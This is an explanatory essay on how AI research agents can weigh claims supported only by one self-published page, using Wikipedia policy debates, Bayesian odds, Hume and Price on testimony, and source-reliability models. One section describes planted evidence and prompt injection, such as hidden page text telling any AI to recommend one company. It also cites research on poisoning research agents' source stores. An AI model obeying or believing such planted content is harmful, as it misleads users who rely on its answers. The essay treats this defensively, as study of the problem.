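# How AI research agents should weigh claims supported by only one self-published source

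## What is a single self-published source, and why do research agents meet so many?

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads web pages and writes an answer or report from them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one to the public. For many claims, the only support the agent finds is one page written by the person or organisation the claim is about. For example, a company's website might give the year it was founded, which no one else has published. The agent then has to decide how far to believe the page and what to tell the user.

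A research agent may repeat a false claim that somebody published so that AI systems would pick it up, or reject a true one because only the party concerned had published it. A rule that guards against one of these errors usually makes the other more likely. Courts and historians have long had the same problem with lone witnesses, and philosophers discuss it under the name of testimony. Research agents differ in that a machine reads the sources and the user often sees only the finished answer.

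An invented example will help. A small company makes sensors, and its own website is the only place that mentions it. The site gives five pieces of information:

- (a) the company's address and its products;
- (b) the year of its founding;
- (c) a claim that it makes the most accurate cheap sensor;
- (d) the name of a university, which it lists as a customer;
- (e) a statement that a rival's sensor failed a test.

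Claims (a) to (c) are self-describing claims, meaning claims a source makes about itself, its products or its own acts. Claim (c) also ranks the company above every competitor. The university could confirm or deny (d). Claim (e) is about someone else, and the company gains if readers believe it.

### How a research agent works

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to buy this company's sensors. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) formalizes what happens next. A planning step splits the task T into smaller questions s₁ to sₙ, such as who makes the sensor, how accurate it is and who uses it. For each question, the agent runs a loop in which it reasons about what it has seen so far, picks an action (a new query or a page to open) and adds the result to its history. A stopping rule ends the loop, leaving a sub-result rᵢ. A last step, Ψ,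 uses the task and the sub-results to produce the answer A = Ψ(T, {r₁, …, rₙ}).

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of planning by agents: parallel, where the agent sets all the smaller questions at once; sequential, where each result shapes the next question; and planning along a branching tree.

The tools are simple. *DeepPlanner* (2025) gives its agent one tool to search Google and another to open pages the agent picks from the results. Search results usually contain only each page's title, address and a line or two of its text. Some tools return more. The search function in *DAGent* (2026) returns ten results by default, with the content of each document.

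In a June 2025 post, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's account of building its research agent. Human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, sites that churn out articles to rank well in search engines, over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Personal blogs are self-published, so some of the better sources the agent passed over were self-published. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agent's prompts, which helped.

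The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that turn web pages into notes for the writer. In DeepResearcher, a separate browsing agent reads pages in turn and passes back a condensed version. In WebThinker, a second language model summarises each page according to what the main agent was looking for when it clicked. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, Claude's research agent also divides the work, with a lead agent coordinating sub-agents for searching and for citation.

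So the model that writes the answer may never receive the page, because Ψ in the formula above works only on the sub-results. If a note on the sensor reads "most accurate in its price range" and leaves out "according to the manufacturer", the agent would have to return to the page to recover the attribution. *DAGent*'s prompt requires the agent to review its research before writing and search again wherever an item is unconfirmed or the evidence is weak. This doesn't settle the sensor maker's case, because another search finds the same page.

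### Self-published, independent and primary

Wikipedia's essay on independent sources distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A source is self-published if its author could publish it without anyone else's approval, independent if it has no stake in the subject, and primary if the material originates there, as with an autobiography or a politician's speech. A secondary source builds on material from elsewhere.

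The confusion is easy to understand, since a company's website describing the company is self-published, has an obvious stake and is primary, all at once. But the editors report that Wikipedia has met every combination of the three, and it takes little effort to find a source with one property and neither of the others:

- **Self-published only.** The essay has an invented "International Insulation Expert" who pays a vanity press to print a book in praise of asbestos. The expert has no tie to the asbestos industry, and if the book draws on other people's studies it is not primary either.
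- **Affiliated only.** A newspaper prints a round-up of published analyses of its owner's other businesses. An editor could have refused the piece, and the material is second-hand, but the owner has a stake.
- **Primary only.** A reporter with no connection to a town watches a flood there and describes it in a newspaper.

Independence is also different from credibility. A company listed on the US stock market must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the regulator. The essay's editors class the 10-K as non-independent because it is the company's statement about itself, even though a false statement in it can lead to prison. Most people would still believe a revenue figure in a 10-K over a disinterested stranger's guess.

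An agent needs a stricter test of independence than Wikipedia's. When a newspaper quotes a chief executive who puts last quarter's revenue at $75 billion, the essay's editors count the article as independent because the newspaper made its own decision to cover the subject and trust the speaker. That test suits an encyclopedia, which uses independence largely to decide whether a subject deserves an article. It is much less useful for checking whether the revenue really was $75 billion, because the figure still comes from the chief executive. For that purpose, a source is independent only if it has no stake in the claim and did not get the claim from the source under examination. Corroboration means support from at least one such source, and a claim without it has a single source, however many pages repeat it.

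### Wikipedia's argument over the word

Wikipedia's editors have argued for years about what counts as self-published, because their rules bar self-published sources from supporting claims about living people other than the author, even when the author is an expert. One editor, FactOrOpinion, gave the example of the historian Timothy Snyder, whose work on fascism other scholars cite widely. Editors could not use what Snyder wrote about Donald Trump and fascism in a Substack newsletter, and had to wait until *The New Yorker* published Snyder's essay on the subject.

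Much of the dispute over what counts as self-published has concerned advocacy groups. In Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/Grey Literature* (2024), a formal debate that closed on 31 December 2024, editors agreed that these groups' reports are not always self-published, but did not settle when they are. In January 2025, the editor FactOrOpinion opened a wider debate, *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025), and put three definitions of "self-published" to the community.

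Under the narrowest definition, a source is self-published when one person or a few people, rather than an organisation, can publish what they like and nobody can stop them. This covers personal websites, forum posts, open wikis and preprints (research papers that their authors post before peer review). An author who hires an editor is still self-publishing, because the editor cannot block publication. The middle definition adds whatever an organisation publishes about itself, even if somebody inside reviewed the text and could have stopped it. The widest definition includes everything except the output of traditional publishers, such as newspapers, standard book publishers and peer-reviewed journals, but it does include what those publishers write about themselves.

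| Definition | Company's "About us" page | Advocacy group's report on an outside subject | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: no barrier to publication | Not self-published | Not self-published | Self-published |
| Middle: also organisations on themselves | Self-published | Not self-published | Self-published |
| Wide: all but traditional publishers | Self-published | Self-published | Self-published |

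The editor WhatamIdoing argued for the widest definition of self-published, reasoning that Coca-Cola's staff write the company's website and Coca-Cola publishes it, and that having 80,000 employees does not make the company work like a newspaper. Another supporter, Void if removed, thought the alternatives made it absurdly easy for a source to avoid the label, since a celebrity's Twitter account would stop being self-published once the intern who runs it had a supervisor.

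Aquillion, on the other side, objected that the widest definition judged outward form rather than reliability. It could demote Amnesty International, Bellingcat and Snopes, which editors already rate as reliable, while favouring any poor outlet that looks like a newspaper. Toadspike pointed out that the middle definition, read literally, makes a BBC news report on a scandal at the BBC self-published. Readers have a reason to trust such a report, because the newsroom is embarrassing its own employer. Void if removed replied that the clause was aimed at corporate material and that better wording could exempt news reports.

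Gnomingstuff objects more broadly that outsiders seldom know what barrier to publication exists. Some organisations exaggerate their internal review, others have one and never mention it, and a change of staff can quickly alter it. This is the most important objection for a research agent that can read only the page.

Bri, Smallbones and Soni (2025), in *Latest news from Centralized discussions*, reported that the debate closed with a consensus to rewrite the section on self-published sources but no consensus for any particular wording.

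Several participants suspected that the label was being used as a proxy for reliability. FactOrOpinion asked why editors did not assess reliability directly, given that Breitbart News is unreliable even though it is not self-published. Enos733 gave the reverse example of an election website showing each candidate's vote count, which is self-published and completely reliable. Without settling this dispute, an agent can ask who could have stopped the page from appearing, and whether that person wanted anything different from what the author wanted. On a company's website, the manager who approves the text has the same interest as the employee who wrote it, so it makes sense to treat the company as the author and the page as self-published, as the middle and wide definitions do. With an advocacy group's report, the answer depends on the group.

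### Why lone sources are common

Many single self-published sources come from small organisations. In the same debate, WhatamIdoing argued that an "organisation" may be only one or two people, and put the number of US businesses with no employees at 30 million, about one for every ten adults. A business gets independent coverage only if an outsider thinks it worth the trouble, and for most of these firms nobody does. A small-town newspaper may report each shop that opens or closes, but it will not test a firm's sensor.

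When an event is first announced, the announcement is almost by definition the only source. More pages follow within hours, but many are what Wikipedia's essay calls "churnalism", news articles that recycle a press release with minor changes. An agent that searches a week later may find a dozen pages that all derive from the original announcement.

Specialist subjects also have few independent sources because the person who wrote an obscure piece of software, or dug a particular site, is often the only person who has written about it. Research findings can circulate as preprints long before a journal accepts them. *When can you cite a preprint invoking expert SPS?*, in Wikipedia's page on citing preprints, recommends accepting a preprint for routine matters, such as where somebody works, and holding back novel claims until after peer review. Unlike an encyclopedia, an agent can't wait for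 peer review when its user wants to know today about last week's finding.

The way agents search also leads them to single sources. Many pages cover a broad question about cheap sensors, but the planning step breaks it into narrow questions, and the founding year of one manufacturer may appear on only one page. *DAGent*'s prompt also tells the agent never to give up, and to try other keywords and related topics when it gets stuck. An agent that follows these instructions will keep searching past well-covered topics until it reaches claims that appear on only one page.

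Some designers may even want their systems to favour self-published sources. The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, published an opinion essay on Grokipedia, the rival encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its chatbot Grok. The essay's writer asked Grok how it ranks sources, and it gave a table that favoured primary, self-published and official sources on most topics. A chatbot's account of its own workings is poor evidence of what it does, as the writer recognised, but it is somewhat better evidence of how the developers want the site to look.

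### Planted evidence and prompt injection

Anyone can self-publish a page, including people who want to deceive an agent. They can plant false evidence on the page or write instructions for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection.

If the sensor maker invented its statement about the rival's failed test in the hope that agents would repeat it to buyers, the statement is planted evidence. If the page also contains white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to recommend this company and ignore the others, that text is prompt injection. The two need different remedies. An agent can refuse every order it finds on a web page and lose almost nothing, since it has no reason to take orders from a page, but it cannot refuse every fact it finds there, because collecting those facts is its job. Security engineers can therefore treat injection as a problem of what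 the agent obeys. The subject here is only planted evidence, where the problem is what the agent believes.

Once an agent has accepted a false fact, the fact can also spread far within the system. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes three research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and Omni-Think, that write their reports from a store of trusted sources, interim findings and earlier searches. Unless the agent recorded where each entry came from and who stood to gain from it, the invented test failure in such a store looks no different from the company's real address.

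## How much should one uncorroborated report change a belief?

Probability theory has a rule for how far a report should move a belief. It works in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, while a ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1.

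The sensor maker's founding year, claim (b), can serve as an example, with some invented figures. The company's site gives the year as 2011. Before reading the site, the agent knew only that the company started in one of twenty equally likely years, so the prior odds on 2011 were 1 to 19. We assume that companies state their own founding year correctly 95% of the time. If 2011 is right, the probability that the site gives 2011 is 0.95. If another year is right, the company must have made a mistake (probability 0.05) and picked 2011 out of nineteen possible wrong years, so the probability is 0.05 ÷ 19, or about 0.0026. Dividing 0.95 by this gives a likelihood ratio of 361. The posterior odds are 361 to 19, or 19 to 1, so one uncorroborated page has raised the agent's belief in 2011 from 5% to 95%.

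The result is very different for claim (c), the boast. Suppose ten companies make cheap sensors and the agent has no idea whose is the most accurate, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The company with the most accurate sensor might advertise the fact with probability, say, 0.9, and a company with a mediocre sensor might make the same boast with probability 0.8. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the agent's belief rises from 10% to 11%.

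The same boast would be better evidence in a stricter market. If heavy fines for false advertising meant that only the three best companies risked making it, the chance of hearing it from a company that was not the best would drop to 0.22. The likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and the belief would rise to 33%. Because the wording is identical in both markets, an agent has to know something about how companies behave to judge how strong the evidence is.

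### Hume, Price and the lottery

The best-known argument for distrusting a lone report comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people believe witnesses only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Hume thought one should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. At least two of these grounds apply to a company's page about its own product, because it is a single source and the company has an interest in the claim.

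Hume added that a report is weaker evidence the more unusual the event it describes. He argued that a miracle goes against all experience, so testimony could establish one only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. If someone told him they had seen a dead man return to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person was lying or had been deceived.

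Hume applied similar caution to ordinary gossip. He observed that in country towns, if two young people of equal rank met twice, the neighbourhood would say they were getting married, and that no sensible person believed such a report without better evidence. Such a wedding is not improbable, but the gossip is worthless as evidence because people enjoy spreading it and would do so whether or not a wedding was planned. Its likelihood ratio is therefore near 1, like that of the boast.

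Hume's test, stated in odds, is that a report makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against the claim. The test is correct in this form, but the ratio is hard to estimate, and Hume's critics found an example where the obvious estimate is badly wrong.

The most useful of these critics was Richard Price, a minister and mathematician. *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018) reports that Price wrote roughly half of the Thomas Bayes essay that gave Bayes's theorem its name, and that he did so because he wanted to refute Hume. In his dissertation on miracles, reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three. It prints nine stories of uncommon events, such as a person living to a hundred, a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. Each event is rarer than a newspaper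 error. A reader who rejected all nine stories for that reason would be treating a newspaper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right.

Price then pointed out that when 50,000 lottery tickets are drawn, any particular order is extremely improbable, yet people believe even an ordinary report of the order. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth".

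Earman explains why with a simpler lottery, which the French mathematician Laplace had analysed. The organisers draw one ticket out of N, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces number 79. If 79 won, the probability of this announcement is 0.9. If another number won, and the witness is equally likely to announce any of the wrong numbers, the probability is 0.1 ÷ (N − 1). The likelihood ratio is therefore 9 × (N − 1). The prior odds that 79 won are 1 to (N − 1), so when the two are multiplied the N − 1 terms cancel, and the odds become 9 to 1 however many tickets there were. The same applies to the founding year. Each additional year in which the company might have started makes 2011 less likely beforehand, but also makes it less likely that a mistake would produce 2011.

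But Price went too far. Earman replaces the lottery with an urn holding one white ball and N − 1 black ones, and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten. A false report of white can only come from mistaking black for white, so the likelihood ratio stays at 9 whatever the size of the urn. The report is 90% likely to be correct if the urn holds two balls, but less than 1% likely if it holds a thousand, because over a thousand draws the witness would report white about a hundred times by mistake and about once correctly.

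One of Price's own examples has this flaw. Somebody draws a ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it was black. Price held that the report is 90% likely to be true. If the witness confuses the colours one time in ten, the probability that the ball was black is one in twelve, or about 8%.

The objection doesn't apply to the newspaper because Price measured its accuracy on the uncommon stories themselves. If two-thirds of those stories have turned out true, that figure already accounts for their rarity, and a reader who marked them down again for being unusual would be counting it twice. A track record therefore helps an agent only if it comes from claims of the same kind, since a website that is right in 95% of what it publishes could still be wrong in most of its startling claims.

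Earman thinks the details of the case determine whether a reported miracle resembles the lottery or the urn. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican (2025) calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument highly controversial. The urn example shows that for any fallible witness, some stories are too improbable to believe on that witness's word, but a sufficiently reliable witness could make any story credible unless it is impossible. The mathematics therefore doesn't support a flat rule that one source can never establish a surprising claim.

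### When the author chooses the falsehood

Price's argument holds only if the witness's errors are random. Earman notes that Laplace considered a witness with an interest in announcing number 79, perhaps because of a side bet. Suppose there are a thousand tickets and all the witness's false reports name 79. The chance of hearing 79 when another number won then rises from 0.1/999 to 0.1. The likelihood ratio drops from 8,991 to 9, and the probability that 79 won drops from 90% to about 1%.

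Planted content works like the side bet. In claim (e), the sensor maker says that a rival's product failed a test. As with the founding year, assume a prior of one in twenty and a company that publishes the truth 95% of the time, but now assume also that whenever the company makes something up, it makes up this claim. The probability of the statement is then 0.95 if the rival failed and 0.05 if it did not, so the ratio is 19 and belief rises to only 50%. The same prior and error rate gave 95% for the founding year.

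Detail doesn't help much either. If the company adds that the test took place on 14 March, the page looks more convincing, but that particular date is about as improbable for a real test as for an invented one, so it cancels out of the calculation. The date becomes useful only when somebody can check it, for example by asking the laboratory what it did that day.

Price wrote that we would readily believe a report that number 1500 came first in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally likely, because number 1 makes a better story. Price also imagined a group of people who had bet on a particular number coming first. They would doubt a report that it had come first if the reporter knew of the bet, even if the reporter had no money at stake. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet, since the stranger had no reason to name that number except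 that it came up.

An agent could ask who would want readers to believe a web page's claim, whether or not it is true. Plenty of people want buyers to think that a competitor's product failed, but hardly anybody wants the world to think that a sensor company started in 2011. The company itself might want to look older than it is, so a suspiciously early year would deserve less trust.

A single report is weaker evidence when an agent finds it by searching for pages that discuss the claim, because the relevant probability is then that *someone* would have published the claim if it were false. Suppose a thousand people would gain from a false claim, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. Even if a true claim were certain to appear somewhere, finding a page that makes it would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. The agent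 would need to know something about the particular author to do better.

### When silence counts

If nobody else mentions a claim, that may be evidence too. Logic textbooks traditionally treat the inference from "there is no evidence for it" to "it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Like any other evidence, silence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of silence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

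*Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes the philosopher Timothy McGrew's method for estimating how strongly a writer's silence about an event counts against its having happened. The method assumes the event happened and multiplies three probabilities: that the writer would have noticed it, would then have recorded it, and that the record would have survived for us to find. The product is the chance of a report, and 1 minus the product is the chance of silence. If all three probabilities are 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If all three are 0.67, silence raises it to just under 60%.

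For a research agent, the last step becomes the chance that its search would find an existing report. Suppose an organiser's website names the winner of a large international championship that ended last week, and the agent finds no other report of the result. Suppose also that a village firm's website gives the year the firm was founded, and the agent finds no other report of that either. In both cases, assume that the website alone would justify 95% belief, and that the agent would be practically certain to find no other report if the claim were false. The other figures are invented.

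| Claim | Others would notice | They would publish | Search would find it | Chance of silence if true | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, good search | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 27% |
| Championship, poor search | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 80% |
| Village firm's founding year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.995 | 95% |

A lack of other coverage counts against the championship claim but is irrelevant to the village firm's, so an agent that marked down every claim for lack of coverage would misjudge small organisations in particular. The middle row shows that an inference from missing coverage can be no more reliable than the agent's search. If a search tool misses one report in five, perhaps because the reports are in another language or behind a paywall, the agent has no reason to be very surprised when it finds nothing.

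The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied the everyday version of this reasoning, "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) summarises his five conditions for relying on it. There must be a source that would cover the matter, its coverage must be reliable, it must have had enough time to report the matter, it must not have reported it, and the person drawing the inference must be able to receive its reports.

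A newspaper column by Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a sports fan who has heard nothing about the sale of a team's star player and can reasonably conclude that the player has not left. A friend of Goldberg's used the same reasoning to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen greatly over two decades, assuming that the news would have reached them. Poverty had in fact fallen, but the fall had received little coverage.

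A language model's own memory often doesn't meet Goldberg's conditions. Its training text ends at some date, and the model has no memory of later events, however well the press covered them. The chance that an agent doesn't recall a championship reportedly held last week is 1 whether or not it took place, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Finding nothing in a live search is evidence against the event only once reporters have had time to write about it.

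Milstead also examines an argument from secondhand silence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels noted that the church historian Eusebius never says that Papias, a second-century bishop, knew the Gospels of Luke and John. Cassels inferred that Papias did not know them, and so they either did not exist yet or had no authority among Christians. This inference needs six probabilities where McGrew's needs three, because both Papias and Eusebius would have had to notice, record and leave a surviving text. If each probability is 0.95, silence still raises the belief that the two Gospels were not yet authoritative from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.6, the belief barely changes. An agent whose sub-agents read the web and pass back short notes faces the same problem as Cassels. If a note mentions no independent coverage, there may be none, or the sub-agent may have seen some and left it out.

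Someone planting a false claim will do best on a subject where others are unlikely to confirm or contradict any claim, true or false. Hume describes how the ancient prophet Alexander began his fraud in the remote region of Paphlagonia, where hardly anyone could expose it. By the time the stories reached Rome, people there had no way to check them. Hume thought that if Alexander had started in Athens, the philosophers would have exposed him throughout the empire. Someone today can do the same as Alexander by choosing a subject that no journalist covers. On such a subject, an agent can learn little from the absence of either corroboration or contradiction.

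### Trust by default, or trust for a reason

All these calculations need the author's error rate, but when the author is unknown, the agent has no track record to get it from. What is a reader justified in believing without it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, including David Hume and Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, including Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

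Coady objects that nobody can collect the reasons reductionism demands. To establish that people generally tell the truth, one would have to check a vast number of reports about history, medicine and everything else. Most people lack the time and would end up checking one person's word against another's. Fricker avoids this problem by requiring only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion. Her critics reply that young children have no such reasons to believe their parents, and that a visitor to a foreign city seems entitled to follow a stranger's directions.

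Reductionists object that default trust permits gullibility. If readers need no positive reason to believe a report, they could justifiably believe a random blogger. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a notebook dropped by aliens, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. A reader who knows nothing about the aliens has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to believe it either.

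George Campbell's eighteenth-century reply to Hume, which Earman also reprints, illustrates the dispute well. Campbell imagined living near a ferry that had crossed a river safely two thousand times. A stranger tells him that he has just seen it sink. Campbell thought common sense would give the man some credit, despite the ferry's record. If a second stranger reported the boat safe, Campbell would be unsure which of them to believe, and would dismiss the story only when several more people agreed with the second. He would also stop giving the story credit if people who knew the first man said he liked to frighten others with invented disasters. Campbell's view is very close to the modern non-reductionist position, with contrary testimony and bad character as the reasons for doubt.

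The odds rule supports Campbell on the ferry only if strangers rarely invent such stories. Suppose the chance that the ferry sank is one in two thousand, and a bystander who saw it sink would certainly say so. If one stranger in ten thousand would invent the story, the man's report justifies about 83% confidence that the ferry sank. If one in a hundred would, it justifies about 5%. A reductionist would say that a hearer needs this sort of background knowledge about how often strangers invent stories before believing anyone.

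Reductionists and non-reductionists differ less about an unknown web author than it first appears. Non-reductionists don't license belief when there are reasons for doubt, and some, such as Goldberg and David Henderson, require the hearer to stay alert for them. An agent that knows that people plant commercial falsehoods has a reason to doubt claim (e) from any unknown company. Tim Kenyon, who defends reductionism, argues that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still draw on the context. For claim (b), the context is that companies know their founding year and seldom gain by misstating it, so reductionists can accept the claim too.

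The camps do disagree about an unknown blogger with no visible motive to mislead, writing on a subject where the agent has no experience of how often such people are right. A non-reductionist may accept the blogger's word, while Fricker would withhold belief. Philosophers' reasons for trusting people seem weaker here than in conversation. Reid appealed to a natural disposition to tell the truth and some sense of when a speaker can't be trusted. Hume thought experience had shown that people tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught lying. An anonymous author has much less to fear from exposure, and a page may have no human author at all. For an agent that reads the open web, Fricker's caution seems the better starting point wherever a false claim would benefit someone, though the case for it is weaker for dull facts that nobody would bother to invent.

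### A witness of unknown reliability

An agent can treat the author's reliability as a second unknown and update it along with its belief in the claim, so it doesn't have to settle on a figure for the author's honesty before it starts. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows how to do this for scientific instruments, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains the same model for witnesses.

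The model assumes that a source is one of two extreme types. With probability r it is fully reliable, and reports the claim if it is true and never if it is false. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which makes the report with probability a regardless of the truth. If the claim is true, the chance of the report is r + a(1 − r), because either type might make it. If the claim is false, only a randomiser would make it, so the chance is a(1 − r). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

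ratio = 1 + r ÷ (a(1 − r))

The ratio grows as the source becomes more trustworthy and shrinks as an untrustworthy source becomes more likely to make the same report anyway. Real sources are rarely fully reliable or fully unreliable, but r can also represent the agent's uncertainty about a partly reliable source. Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a minimal picture of a source one knows almost nothing about.

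Suppose the agent starts with no idea whether the sensor maker is reliable and sets r at 50%. A randomiser would pick one of twenty founding years at random, so a is 0.05. It would boast nine times out of ten, so a is 0.9. For the rival's failed test, take the worst case of a company that would publish the story no matter what, so a is 1. Treat each claim as if it were the only one the agent had read:

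| Claim | Belief before | a | Likelihood ratio | Belief after | Trust in the source after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Founded in 2011 | 5% | 0.05 | 21 | 53% | 50% |
| (c) Most accurate cheap sensor | 10% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 19% | 10% |
| (e) Rival's sensor failed a test | 5% | 1 | 2 | 10% | 5% |

The last column follows from the rule that a report multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h ÷ a, where h is the prior probability of the claim. A source therefore loses trust when it makes an improbable claim that an unreliable source would be likely to make. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a reader who finds a distant acquaintance endorsing the claim that vaccines cause autism. The reader should trust the acquaintance less, but also believe the claim slightly more.

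When a is 1, as it is for planted content, the ratio reduces to 1 ÷ (1 − r), which depends only on r, the agent's confidence in the author, and not on the claim. The odds double if the agent is 50% sure of the author and grow tenfold if it is 90% sure.

The model can't represent a systematic liar, who says a claim is true only when it is false. A rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson can, because it lets reliability range from perfect truthfulness to perfect falsehood. But in that model, as Merdes and colleagues point out, the reader's prior opinion of a source can decide whether its report counts for a claim or against it. Leaving out liars matters little for planted content. A company that wants buyers to distrust a rival would publish a damaging claim whether or not it was true, and the model already covers this by setting *a* close to 1.

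A more serious weakness of both models is that a reader's trust in a source depends partly on whether the source agrees with what the reader already believes. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with a pregnancy test, whose accuracy doctors can establish by waiting to see who is pregnant. An agent reading an unfamiliar page seldom has such outcomes to check against. Suppose its training data is out of date, and it assigns a 1% chance to an event that happened last month. With r and a both at 50%, a correct report raises its belief to just 3% and cuts its trust in the source from 50% to 2%. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this problem.

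The agent can also err in the opposite way, by letting trust spread too easily from one claim to another. Suppose it confirms the sensor maker's address, claim (a), in a public register. A randomiser would have given the right address perhaps one time in a thousand, so the model multiplies the odds that the company is reliable by about 1,000. If the agent then applies this trust to the claim about the rival's failed test, its belief in the failure rises from 10% to 98% just because the company gave its own address correctly. Anyone planting a false claim could exploit this by surrounding it with true claims that are easy to check. The agent needs a separate estimate of r for each kind of claim, because a company can be honest about its address and still make false claims about its competitors.

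## When can a source be trusted about itself?

Wikipedia's editors keep most self-published material out of articles, but they make an exception for what people and organisations publish about themselves. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a company's website or a politician's tweet can support a statement about its own author, who needs no expertise in anything. The policy's April 2024 text attaches five conditions:

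- The material must not be unduly self-serving or make an exceptional claim.
- It must not make claims about third parties.
- It must not make claims about events that don't directly concern the source.
- There must be no reasonable doubt that it is authentic.
- The article as a whole must not rest mainly on such material.

Editors have since argued over what "self-published" means, but they have kept the exception. In March 2026, Wikipedia's essay *Avoid self-descriptions* still cited the exception's ban on unduly self-serving material.

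### What each condition prevents

The ban on unduly self-serving or exceptional claims keeps advertising out. Almost everything on a company's website serves the company somehow, since even a correct address brings in customers, so the ban's scope depends heavily on the word "unduly", which the policy doesn't define. A workable reading is to apply the previous section's test and exclude claims the company would have published even if they were false, which rules out boasts but allows the address.

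The ban on claims about third parties guards against two abuses. A company can damage another organization's reputation, as in claim (e) about the rival's failed test, or use that reputation to make itself look respectable, as the small firm does with the university's name in claim (d). In both cases, the other party had no say in what the page contains. The boast in claim (c) arguably fails this condition too, because a company can't rank itself first without ranking every competitor lower.

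The condition on unrelated events is more about knowledge than honesty. The sensor maker knows when it moved offices. If it also stated on its site that air pollution in Delhi doubled last winter, it would be repeating other people's measurements, and an agent would do better to find those. Claim (e) may fail this condition too. If the company tested the rival's sensor itself, the test was its own act, but if someone else did, the company is reporting a test it may never have seen.

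Authenticity matters because the other conditions assume that the sensor maker wrote the page, so an impostor's page could satisfy all of them.

The last condition prevents articles that amount to advertisements even though every statement in them is accurate. Wikipedia's page *Articles with a single source* counts articles whose only source comes from the subject's own organisation among the least permissible. Wikipedia's essay on independent sources warns that without outside sources an article can turn into a directory listing or a sales brochure. An agent asked whether to buy the sensor could make the same mistake. It could write a page of true statements about the product range but omit that the sensors tend to break after six months, because the company doesn't advertise that.

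But an agent can't apply this condition literally. If a user asks only when a company started, the whole answer will rest on the company's own page, and refusing to answer wouldn't help the user. A version suited to agents would let them accept plain facts about a subject from its own page, but not claims about how good its product is.

Leaving aside authenticity and the balance of the whole answer, the conditions sort the five claims like this:

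| Claim | Unduly self-serving or exceptional? | About a third party? | About an unrelated event? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Address and products | No | No | No | Yes |
| (b) Founding year | No, unless suspiciously early | No | No | Yes |
| (c) Most accurate cheap sensor | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| (d) University is a customer | Slightly | Yes | No | No |
| (e) Rival's sensor failed a test | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the company ran the test | No |

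The results for (a), (b), (c) and (e) agree with the calculations in the previous section. Claim (d) is harder because most companies that name a customer probably do have that customer, so an agent that followed Wikipedia here would discard a lot of true information.

### The best authority on itself?

A source is clearly the best authority on some claims about itself. If a sensor maker's site gives customers thirty days to return a product, that is the returns policy, because the company sets the policy by publishing it. A newspaper that printed fourteen days would be wrong. A company's announcement that it will close a factory proves that it announced the closure, but not that the factory will close. Wikipedia's verifiability policy follows the same reasoning, forbidding editors to cite Wikipedia articles as sources except when the subject is Wikipedia.

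A source's claims about its own beliefs and values are harder to trust. Only a company's managers know whether they care about their customers' privacy, but they would claim to care whether or not they did. A page saying that they care is good evidence of how they want the public to see them, but much weaker evidence of what they think or do.

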